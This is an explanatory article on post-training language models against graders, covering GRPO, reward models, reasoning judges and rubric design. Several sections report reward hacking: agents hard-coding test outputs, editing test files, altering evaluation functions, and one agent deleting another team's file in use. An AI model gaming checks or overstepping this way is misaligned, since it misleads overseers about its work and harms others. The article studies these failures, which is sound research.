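# Training language models on open-ended tasks with learned graders: generative reward models, rubrics and how they are gamed

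## How a language model is trained against a grader

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model is fluent but not much use as an assistant, so they train it further in a phase called post-training. In post-training, the model usually first learns to imitate good example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

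The model being trained is called the policy. A grader scores the policy's answers, and the score is the reward. Some graders are fixed programs, called checkers, such as a script that compares the last number in a solution with the answer key, or a test suite that runs the policy's code. A learned grader is a trained model whose scores depend on what it learned from examples. Nobody knows how to write a checker for medical advice, essays or research summaries, so developers use a learned grader, now often a language model that scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

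Reinforcement learning makes the policy better at getting a high score, but the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists proxies such as user ratings for helpful conversation and unit tests for working code. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or drops.

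### One training step

For a prompt x, the policy gives every possible answer y some probability, written π(y|x). Training tries to raise the average reward of the answers that the policy samples. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, a study from Tencent AI Lab and Soochow University, write out the direction in which the weights have to move. Simplified a little, it is the average, over sampled answers, of

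r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

The right-hand factor is the change in the weights that would make answer y more likely, and the left-hand factor is the answer's reward. Each update therefore pushes the policy toward repeating the answer it sampled, in proportion to the reward. The formula doesn't include the reason an answer scored well, so the update reinforces a wrong answer that gets full marks just as it would a right one.

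If training weights each answer by its raw score, and a grader gives everything between 7 and 8 out of 10, then every answer is pushed strongly upward in probability, including the bad ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*).

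Say the prompt is a multiplication, 17 × 24, and the policy writes four solutions. Three end in a wrong number and one ends in 408. A checker compares each with the key and returns 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so:

- each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58;
- the right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73.

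The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct solution, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, with weight 0.58. Each update covers many prompts at once. The policy then samples new solutions and the cycle repeats, typically for hundreds or thousands of steps.

If every answer in a group gets the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Su and colleagues, who normalise over a whole batch of answers, set the rewards to zero in that case.) Marks of 0 and 100 give the same advantages as marks of 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If one answer in a group of n scores 1 and the rest score 0, that one answer's advantage is √(n − 1), or about 3.9 in a group of sixteen. Such a large advantage is useful when a policy solves a hard problem for the first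 time. But if all sixteen answers are wrong and the grader gives one of them a point by mistake, that answer also gets an advantage of about 3.9. The method therefore amplifies grading errors most on hard prompts, where real successes are rare.

Left to itself, the policy could drift a long way from ordinary language in pursuit of reward. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Su and colleagues subtract this from each normalised reward:

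β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π_ref is the reference policy and β, fixed at 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty. Even with so small a β, the penalty can be large because small shifts in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If each token in a 500-token answer has become 22% more likely than it was under the reference policy, the logarithm comes to about 100 and the answer loses about one point, more than half of the +1.73 above. The original GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, for much the same purpose.

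Su and colleagues justify the penalty by pointing to bias in the reward model. A grader is most reliable on answers similar to those its makers had in mind, and the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to these for longer. But it discourages departures that improve the answer as strongly as those that only fool the grader.

### Where the score comes from

The method that made chat assistants practical was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot read and rate every answer that a policy writes over a training run, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a model to predict them. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The reward model assigns each answer a number, and training adjusts those numbers so that the difference between them predicts the choice, usually through the formula

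P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 1 between the scores means raters should pick A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The result is a scalar reward model, which reads text and outputs one number without any written reasoning. The policy then trains against it as it would against any other grader. The number predicts how raters would choose between answers like those in the comparisons. As reinforcement learning continues, the policy's answers become less like those, and past some point the score can rise while quality falls.

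DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided using a learned reward model when it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied GRPO directly to its base model, with no example solutions to imitate. Rules assigned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of how several research projects unfolded, quotes the developers' finding that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. They also decided against a model that scores each step of the reasoning, because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate one is right, and the scoring model would need repeated retraining. In its discussion of limitations, *DeepSeek-R1* says that a model-assigned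 reward becomes easier to exploit the longer training goes on.

A grader with rare faults may work well for a short run because the policy never produces a response that exploits them. A long run on many prompts makes such a response much more likely, and GRPO reinforces it strongly when it scores well above the others in its group.

Training like R1-Zero's is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the reward comes from a checker or a comparison with a reference answer. Su and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters), on 30,000 school mathematics questions, using a rule that gave a point when the reference answer appeared in the response. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from 43.4% to 57.2%. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate the reference answers raised it only to 45.7%, and an off-the-shelf model about ten times the size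 scored 47.4%. On college-level exam questions from many subjects, the rule-based reward raised the small model's accuracy from 15.0% to 24.2%, only slightly above the 23.1% reached by imitation.

### Exploiting a grader and tampering with it

Some graders leave more room for reward hacking than others. A grader's corruptibility is how far optimisation can raise its score through features unrelated to what it is meant to measure. Corruptibility is different from accuracy on ordinary answers. A learned grader might agree with experts on 95 answers in 100 and still be highly corruptible, if a certain phrase reliably earns a point and the policy can find it. A crude checker might fail many correct solutions for bad formatting but still be hard to corrupt, because the only way to get the point is to produce the right number.

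A policy can get an undeserved score by exploiting the grader's mistakes or by tampering with the grader itself. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets programming problems in an environment that makes both easy. An agent can exploit the tests by hard-coding their expected outputs, so that the tests run as designed but pass a program that doesn't solve the problem. It can also tamper with the tests by editing the file that holds them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offered 13 frontier models shortcuts of both kinds, including working out answers from metadata near the task and altering the evaluation functions.

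Tampering with a grader requires access to it. An agent with a command line may be able to reach the grader's files, but a policy that just writes an essay controls only the text that the judge will read. Exploitation is therefore the main concern for open-ended writing, and file permissions do not help against it.

### Do learned graders bring the problem back?

Checkers never eliminated the reward hacking seen in RLHF, so it isn't quite accurate to say that learned graders reintroduce it.

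A test suite checks a program on only a few inputs, so a program can pass and still be wrong on others. Tasks can also be flawed. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The same defect in a training task would do harm, because a correct solution would score zero, with an advantage of −0.58, and any solution in the group that earned the point would be a different one. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers now have to design training tasks carefully so that models do not settle on unintended solutions that score well. Its examples come from coding, a field well suited to checkers.

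Released models still cheat on tasks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary jobs. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed rates of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, each averaged over 25 scenarios. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. However, Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the company repeats each variant only five times, and that the uncertainty around Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using, which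 is bad conduct but not quite gaming a checker. Because the test covers finished products, it cannot show which graders the models were trained against or whether the models gamed them.

Learned graders sometimes do better than fixed rules in direct comparisons. Su and colleagues also trained policies against language models that read the response next to the reference answer and return 0 or 1. Accuracy on the mathematics questions reached 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter grader and 62.7% with a 72-billion-parameter one, against 57.2% with an all-or-nothing rule. I would discount the 62.7% somewhat because the same 72-billion-parameter model graded the responses in both training and the final test, although its marks agreed closely with those of GPT-4o, a model from another developer. The worst result came from a different fixed rule, which gave partial credit for words shared with the reference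 answer, a very poor proxy for correct mathematics. Accuracy with that rule was 41.7%, below that of the untrained model.

Learned graders can also detect when a model cheats a checker. Gabor and colleagues tried several ways to catch cheating in their environment. They found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra tests the agent had not seen added very little.

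A checker differs from a learned grader mostly in what happens after someone finds a fault. The script for 17 × 24 looks for 408 and ignores tone, length, confidence and everything else that might sway a reader. It has fairly few possible faults: the key is wrong, the script picks up the wrong number, or the rule accepts a response that contains 408 among twenty guesses. The rule that Su and colleagues used, which looks for the reference answer in the response, seems open to that last fault. An engineer can list these faults and fix each one without affecting the others. Researchers can even plant faults on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known exploits into command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

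A learned grader is useful because it reads the whole answer, but this also means that anything in the answer can affect the score. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^2500 possible texts of 500 tokens. The grader can score any of them, but its developers have checked its verdicts on perhaps tens of thousands. It could be wrong about any of the rest, and engineers have no list of its errors to work through. Fixing an error usually means training the grader on new data or giving it a new instruction, and either can change its verdicts on answers unrelated to the original error.

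The difference is one of degree, and it narrows as tasks get bigger. An agent with access to a file system can fool a test suite in many ways, and nobody can be sure of listing them all. Efroni tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent exploits that the prompt does not anticipate, which suggests that not every exploit can be listed in advance. Still, where a well-maintained checker is available, I expect it to be harder to game than a learned grader for the same amount of training.

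### Tasks with no checker

Often no rule can check an answer, even in subjects where questions have right answers. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the real mathematics exam questions they examined had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, and only 45.4% of those from mixed subjects. Part of the reason is that the answers are long. The reference answers in their mathematics test set average between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, compared with about one word in the standard mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH. Two correct 50-word explanations may have almost no phrases in common, so a rule that matches strings will mark one of them wrong.

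In those cases an expert has written down the right answer, and a language model can compare a response with it. Advice to a patient with chest pain has no single right answer, since many different replies would be good. A good reply gets the medicine right, asks about the symptom that changes the urgency, is clear about when to call an ambulance, and doesn't bury this under a page of caveats. A program can count the words in a reply or search it for "ambulance", but it can't check whether the advice is sound. A policy trained against the word search would soon mention ambulances in every reply, whether or not the patient might need one.

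DeepSeek ran into the same limit when it moved from R1-Zero, which it trained with rule-based rewards alone, to the full R1, which also had to handle general requests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, describes a pipeline in which an earlier round of reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks. The last round covered every kind of request, and for it DeepSeek brought back neural reward models that score by human preference.

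## Building a judge that reasons in words

A developer who wants a grader for general requests starts from a language model, because it can already read the answer. The developer's first decision is how the model should express its verdict.

### From a bare number to written reasoning

The oldest design replaces the model's last layer, which normally outputs a probability for every possible next token, with a layer that outputs one number. This gives the scalar reward model of RLHF. Developers train it on pairs in which a rater preferred one answer, y_w, to another, y_l. They minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, named after two statisticians who published on paired comparisons in 1952:

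L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The σ term is the probability the model assigns to a rater picking y_w, so the loss is large when the model gave the rater's actual choice a low probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A model trained this way can rank answers to one prompt, which is all that GRPO needs, but an essay and a medical reply that both score 7 may not be equally good.

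The number can also be very high for a wrong answer. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a man who cancels a $60 cable package and instead takes Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both. He saves $34. One solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42. A verifier with a numerical output gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct.

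Zhang and colleagues keep the model's ordinary output layer and ask it whether the answer is correct, yes or no. The score is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". They also train the model to write out a check of the solution before it answers. On the cable problem, the model calculates in its written check that the bundle costs $20 before the discount, and the score drops to 0.0015. That score is an average over 32 separately sampled checks, because any one of them may contain a mistake. On a harder algebra problem with a wrong solution, the average was 0.438, which suggests that many of the checks missed the error. The numerical verifier gave the same solution 0.827.

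To teach a model to write such checks, developers need examples of them. They can have the model write its own and keep those that end in the right verdict, but a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning gets through. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the model a correct solution while it wrote the training examples, and withheld that solution when they trained the verifier. When the finished verifier picked the best of several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

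*Generative Reward Models* (2024) applies the idea to preferences. The model reads two answers and outputs a token indicating the better one, with or without reasoning first. One version fine-tunes the model on its own reasoning, and another uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model.

### What the judge reads

A judge can score one answer at a time (pointwise grading) or read two and pick the better one (pairwise grading). Pairwise grading fits the available data, because raters mostly supply comparisons. Most people find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7.

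A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the two responses, a problem researchers call position bias. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge on questions with known answers, showing it each pair of responses in both orders. The model chose the better response about 54% of the time in either order, but it was right in both orders on only 30% of pairs. Swapping the responses changed its verdict on 44% of pairs.

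The judge may also get a reference answer, because checking whether a response matches one is easier than deciding whether the response is correct. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the judge sees the question, the expert's answer and only the last line of the response. It answers yes or no, with instructions to answer no when in doubt. The reward is either that verdict or the probability of the verdict token, which gives partial credit when the judge is unsure. Partial credit made no real difference in mathematics. On the mixed-subject exam questions, it raised the policy's accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm and from 28.1% to 30.0% with another, but not at all with a third.

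Running a 72-billion-parameter judge on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter one to imitate it. They ran a round of reinforcement learning with the large judge, saved its 160,000 verdicts, and fine-tuned the small model on them. Because the policy was changing during that round, the examples include the odd formatting and half-finished answers that a judge has to grade in real training. Policies trained against the small judge did about as well as those trained against the large one.

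Training with the small judge also continued to improve accuracy as the number of training questions grew. Between 20,000 and 100,000 questions, the policy trained with the small judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0% on the mixed-subject questions, while the policy trained with the string-matching rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. Su and colleagues do not identify the cause of the drop, but the policy may have learned to put several guesses in one response. The large judge again graded the final test, so errors it shares with the small judge could have inflated the 35.0%, but they would not explain why the rule-trained policy got so much worse.

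### Doing without a judge

A developer who has a reference answer can train without a judge. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward from the policy itself. The policy writes its reasoning and a final answer. The training program then replaces the final answer with the reference answer and computes the probability that the policy gives to each token of the reference. The reward is the average of these probabilities, which should be high if the reasoning leads toward the right answer.

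Averaging the token probabilities works better here than the more usual method of multiplying them. Suppose the reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05, as might happen with a slightly unexpected synonym, increases the average only from 0.54 to 0.55, but it increases the length-adjusted product (the cube root of the product, for three tokens) from 0.18 to 0.32.

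Some reference answers are easy to guess without reasoning, so Yu and colleagues subtract the score the reference gets when the policy answers straight away. They set negative results to zero and drop prompts whose rewards are all close together.

When training started from Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 53.6% across seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based reward and 52.0% for a rival system with a purpose-built verifier model. Its advantage over the rule-based reward was larger with Llama 3.1 (42.3% against 38.5%) and smaller with Gemma 2.

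All seven benchmarks consist of questions with definite answers, and the method probably depends on that. A reference reply to the patient with chest pain would be only one of many good replies, and reasoning that led to a different good reply would receive little reward. A judge for such requests therefore has to work without a reference reply.

### Training the judge: DeepSeek-GRM

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built a judge of this kind, DeepSeek-GRM, from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it writes down the principles that matter for that prompt, criticises each answer against them, and scores each from 1 to 10.

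The use of principles came from a small preliminary experiment. On a set of hard chat comparisons, untrained Gemma picked the better answer 59.1% of the time. Writing its own principles first raised that to 64.0%, and using principles written by GPT-4o, filtered to keep those that led to the correct verdict, raised it to 68.0%. The filter can't be used on a new prompt because it requires knowing the correct verdict. But the result suggested that good principles help, so Liu and colleagues trained the judge to write better ones. Their method, self-principled critique tuning, has two stages.

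In the first stage, the judge learns by imitation. A model judges sets of answers for which the best one is already known, several times each. The developers discard judgements that disagree with the label, along with any prompt the model judged correctly every time, since it is too easy to be useful for training. When the model repeatedly fails on a prompt, they can reveal the best answer and ask for a judgement anyway, although the model sometimes takes shortcuts to that answer in its critique. They then fine-tune the judge on the remaining judgements, mixed with general instruction data.

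The second stage trains the judge as the policy, using reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge writes principles, critiques and scores, and a simple rule gives it +1 if the answer labelled best scores strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. Developers can therefore train the judge with RLVR, because a program can check whether the judge agreed with the label on an essay even though it can't check the essay itself. However, the labels usually come from human preferences, and the judge inherits any flaws in them.

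The judge averaged 68.8% across four sets of comparisons after imitation and 69.9% after reinforcement learning. Without the written principles, it averaged 67.5%. A scalar model built from the same Gemma model and trained on compatible data averaged 68.6%, so using a single written verdict was only slightly better than using a scalar score.

### Asking the judge several times

The difference is bigger when the judge gives more than one verdict. A scalar model gives an answer the same score every time, while a judge that writes can produce different principles and scores each time. Liu and colleagues add up these scores. Accuracy rose from 67.9% with a single sampled verdict to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Adding scores also makes ties less common, because 32 scores between 1 and 10 can sum to anything from 32 to 320.

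They raised accuracy further, to 72.8%, by training a second model to spot poor critiques and counting only the better half of the 32. The second model is a scalar reward model, so their method still relies on the design they set out to replace.

The first eight verdicts gave most of the benefit. Adding scores cancels errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but a judge's consistent preference for longer answers remains even after adding all 32.

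### What J1 and RM-R1 change

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge, J1, without human comparisons. For each of 17,000 real user requests, a language model slightly altered the request and answered the altered version. That answer was fluent but missed what the user asked, so it served as the worse response in a pair. Another 5,000 pairs came from mathematics, where a wrong final answer identified the worse response. They trained the judge on these pairs with GRPO, presenting each pair in both orders. One version of the judge earned the reward only if it chose correctly in both orders, which discourages position bias.

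In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge first decides whether the request calls for reasoning or chat. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights, and applies the rubric. Training more commonly uses rubrics written in advance, one for each prompt. The judge learns this format from about 8,700 examples written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3, which had to explain why the labelled answer was better. It is then trained with reinforcement learning.

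With a 32-billion-parameter model, RM-R1 averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for the same model trained on the same data to output only the verdict. Nearly all of the advantage came from two of the benchmarks. On RewardBench, the best known of the three, the gap was half a point (91.4% against 90.9%). In a step-by-step comparison on RewardBench, plain reinforcement learning raised the untrained model's score from 85.8% to 89.5%, and telling the judge to write rubrics or solutions added only another 0.6 points.

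The table compares some of these judges. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has one part based on people's votes between chatbot answers and another based on questions with known answers.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, 27B (DeepSeek) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, one verdict | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, 32 filtered verdicts | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
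| Llama 3.3, 70B, no judge training | 85.4 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 |

J1's training raised Llama's accuracy by 7.2 points where answers are right or wrong, and by 0.4 points where people voted for the answer they liked. The scalar model, which is less than half the size, predicts those votes better than any of the judges in the table that write out their judgments. People disagree about such answers, so no judge could get close to 100%, and small gaps may mean little. Still, reasoning seems to help a judge mostly by letting it catch mistakes. That is useful for grading medical advice, which contains many claims that could be wrong, and probably less useful for grading a short story.

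### Good verdicts for bad reasons

Reinforcement learning rewards DeepSeek-GRM, J1 and RM-R1 only for their verdicts. It does not check whether their reasoning is true, so a judge can be rewarded for reaching the labelled verdict through false reasoning.

One of RM-R1's showcase examples may be a case of this. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge writes a sensible rubric, with 40% of the weight on accuracy, and correctly prefers the second of two responses. One of its objections to the first is that "vision loss" is not typical of the disease, but sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and loss of sight is a recognised complication. A policy trained with this judge could learn to leave out something true.

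*EnGRICH* (October 2026) grades the judge's critique as well as its choice, which makes it harder for the judge to score well by luck. A language model lists one to five points that a good comparison of the two answers should address. A separate verifier reads the critique, with the final choice removed so that it cannot influence the marking, and labels how the critique deals with each point. A program turns these labels into a score. The judge can then see where its critique fell short and revise it. However, the language model that lists the points may share the judge's misconceptions.

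*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges trained to give only a verdict with judges trained by GRPO to think first. It uses each judge to train a policy and then has the policies compete, rather than relying on the judges' accuracy on fixed pairs. A policy's answers drift during training, so benchmark accuracy is at best a rough guide to how well a judge will train a policy.

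### The policy as its own judge

Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2 grade its own work on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each prompt, then acted as a critic and ranked them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics state the assistant's general values, some are meant to stop reward hacking, and others, written by Moonshot's data team, cover particular kinds of request. The critic may weigh a rubric against its own preferences unless Moonshot has made that rubric mandatory.

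Using the same model as policy and critic removes the need to build a second model, and the critic improves as the policy does. It also looks circular, because a model that is biased toward grand-sounding conclusions will write them, reward itself for them and then write more.

Moonshot keeps training the critic during reinforcement learning. The same run includes mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers, and Moonshot updates the critic using the checked results of the policy's latest attempts. This keeps the critic training on answers from the current policy, whose style may have drifted far from the original preference data. Moonshot argues that the critic's improved judgement carries over to tasks without checkable answers.

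Skill learned from checked problems may partly carry over to open-ended tasks. A critic that has learned to spot a faulty step in a proof might also spot one in an essay's argument. But checked mathematics provides no information about whether a story is dull. In J1, judge training improved accuracy on known answers far more than on human votes, which suggests that the carry-over to taste is weak. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* asserts the benefit without comparing the updated critic with one that was not updated. Moonshot evidently did not rely on it completely, since it also wrote rubrics against reward hacking and, for instruction-following tasks, added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have met a requirement.

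### The price of comparing eight answers

Kimi K2's critic ranks answers by comparing them in pairs, which takes many more judge calls as the group grows. If the policy writes eight answers to one prompt, scoring each answer separately takes eight calls. Comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls, or 56 if the judge compares each pair in both orders to guard against position bias.

Whitehouse and colleagues report that most of their pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, and the pointwise judge at 300 to 400. Taking 350 for the latter gives these rough totals:

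| Method | Judge calls | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 8 | 2,800 |
| Compare seven answers with the eighth, both orders | 14 | 7,000 |
| Compare every pair, one order | 28 | 14,000 |
| Compare every pair, both orders | 56 | 28,000 |

Grading a group of sixteen answers would take 16 calls pointwise, or 240 if the judge compared every pair in both orders. Yu and colleagues sample eight answers to each of 768 prompts before updating the policy, which would take 6,144 pointwise calls per round or 43,008 pairwise. Their own method needs no written verdicts, only one pass through the policy for each answer and one more for each prompt. A judge like DeepSeek-GRM, which accepts several answers at once, could in principle score all eight answers to a prompt in a single call.

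The extra calls do not seem to improve accuracy much. The 70-billion-parameter J1, judging pairs with known answers, was right about 72.5% of the time whichever order the answers came in, but it was right in both orders for only 61.2% of pairs. A pointwise version, trained on the same pairs, scored the two answers separately and earned a reward if the better one scored higher. It ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 13.7%. With ties settled by coin toss, it would be right on about 71.9%, close to the pairwise judge's 72.5%.

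Ties are a problem in GRPO because it learns only from differences within a group, but breaking them takes little compute. Whitehouse and colleagues found that averaging several scores for each answer made ties rarer and the rankings more accurate. A developer could score each of the eight answers seven times with the same number of calls as the 56 pairwise comparisons.

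## Writing a rubric and turning it into a reward

For open-ended tasks, a judge that scores answers one at a time usually scores them against a rubric. Someone has to write the rubric, and a program has to turn the judge's marks into a single reward. Choices at both steps change what the policy learns.

### Where the criteria come from

An early approach used one short list of principles for every prompt. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote such a list, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply it. This let them train a less harmful assistant without asking people to label any answers as harmful. When they wanted different behaviour, they could edit the list instead of collecting new labels.

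General principles such as "be accurate" apply to advice on both chest pain and tax, but they don't specify which facts either answer needs. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, with weights that reflect clinical importance. OpenAI designed HealthBench as a test, and researchers often use it to measure whether rubric training has worked. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and finds that rubrics specific to one query are the best at distinguishing good responses from bad.

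Physicians' time is expensive, and a training run may need rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts, so language models write most training rubrics. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in *RubricHub*, a project led by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Medicine and science each account for just over a quarter of the prompts, and the rest cover instruction following, writing and chat.

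Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each draft a rubric from the prompt and a sample answer, because a rubric based on the prompt alone tends to be generic or drift away from the task. The drafts are then merged so that one model's blind spots matter less. A strong answer may already meet nearly all of the merged criteria, so a model compares two of the best answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. For a programming question, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement that the code handle a particular edge case efficiently.

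Li and colleagues measured how much each step helped by training a 14-billion-parameter policy on the resulting rubrics. Most of the gain came from rubrics that a single model wrote unaided, which raised the policy's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 60.9. Sample answers and writing guidelines raised the score to 63.8, merging several drafts raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2.

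### What makes a criterion usable

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (40 × 65 × 0.3), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the dose in the reference answer is about 150.

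One criterion, with the top weight of 5, requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A judge can check this without medical knowledge, because the dose is either in the answer or not. If the criterion were "recommends a safe dose", the judge would have to know which doses are safe. Gunjal and colleagues want every criterion to be self-contained in this way. They also tried using the same generic list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", and the resulting policy did worse than policies trained on rubrics written for each prompt.

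The bicarbonate rubric, however, probably rewards the same work twice. One criterion gives 5 points for applying the formula, and another gives 3 points for showing the steps of the calculation. The line "40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780" probably satisfies both, so it would earn 8 of the 22 positive points, while the recommended dose, which is what the patient receives, earns 5. Duplicate criteria give extra weight to whatever they have in common, even if nobody decided that it should count for more.

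Li and colleagues' guidelines are meant to prevent such problems. Each criterion should test one thing, avoid vague words and rest on evidence visible in the answer, and three or more graders should reach consistent scores with the rubric. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) also ask for objective criteria that each cover one aspect of quality. They cite evidence that giving undeserved credit often harms reinforcement learning more than withholding deserved credit.

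Rubric writers seem to do better when they can see some answers. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists written from the instruction alone with checklists whose writer had also seen answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. In a manual check of 50 instructions, they preferred the checklist informed by answers 56% of the time and the other 38%. The biggest difference was whether each item tested a single thing (90% against 68%).

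### Criteria that tell answers apart

A criterion can be specific, clear and unique but still not help train the policy. If all eight answers in a group meet it, it adds the same amount to every score and leaves the answers' advantages unchanged.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) introduces a method called recursive rubric decomposition to replace such criteria. For each prompt, the method collects eight answers from strong models, and a language model drafts a rubric. Whenever more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Explains the treatment" might lead to "explains why the first dose should be only part of the calculated amount". The method also rejects criteria that overlap with existing ones. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals, by which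 time the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20.

Another filter removes any criterion that favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o. This is an easy way to catch criteria that reward worse answers, but it could also remove a good criterion on brevity or caution if the weaker model does better on it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend switching the filter off for such topics.

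They tested the rubrics by giving them to GPT-4o and asking it to pick the better of two answers. The pairs of answers came from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and from the human-vote part of PPE.

| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
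| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered the judge's accuracy on JudgeBench to below chance. Shen and colleagues think generic criteria distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, because they count an answer as preferred only if its total score is strictly higher, and two answers that meet the same generic criteria get equal totals.

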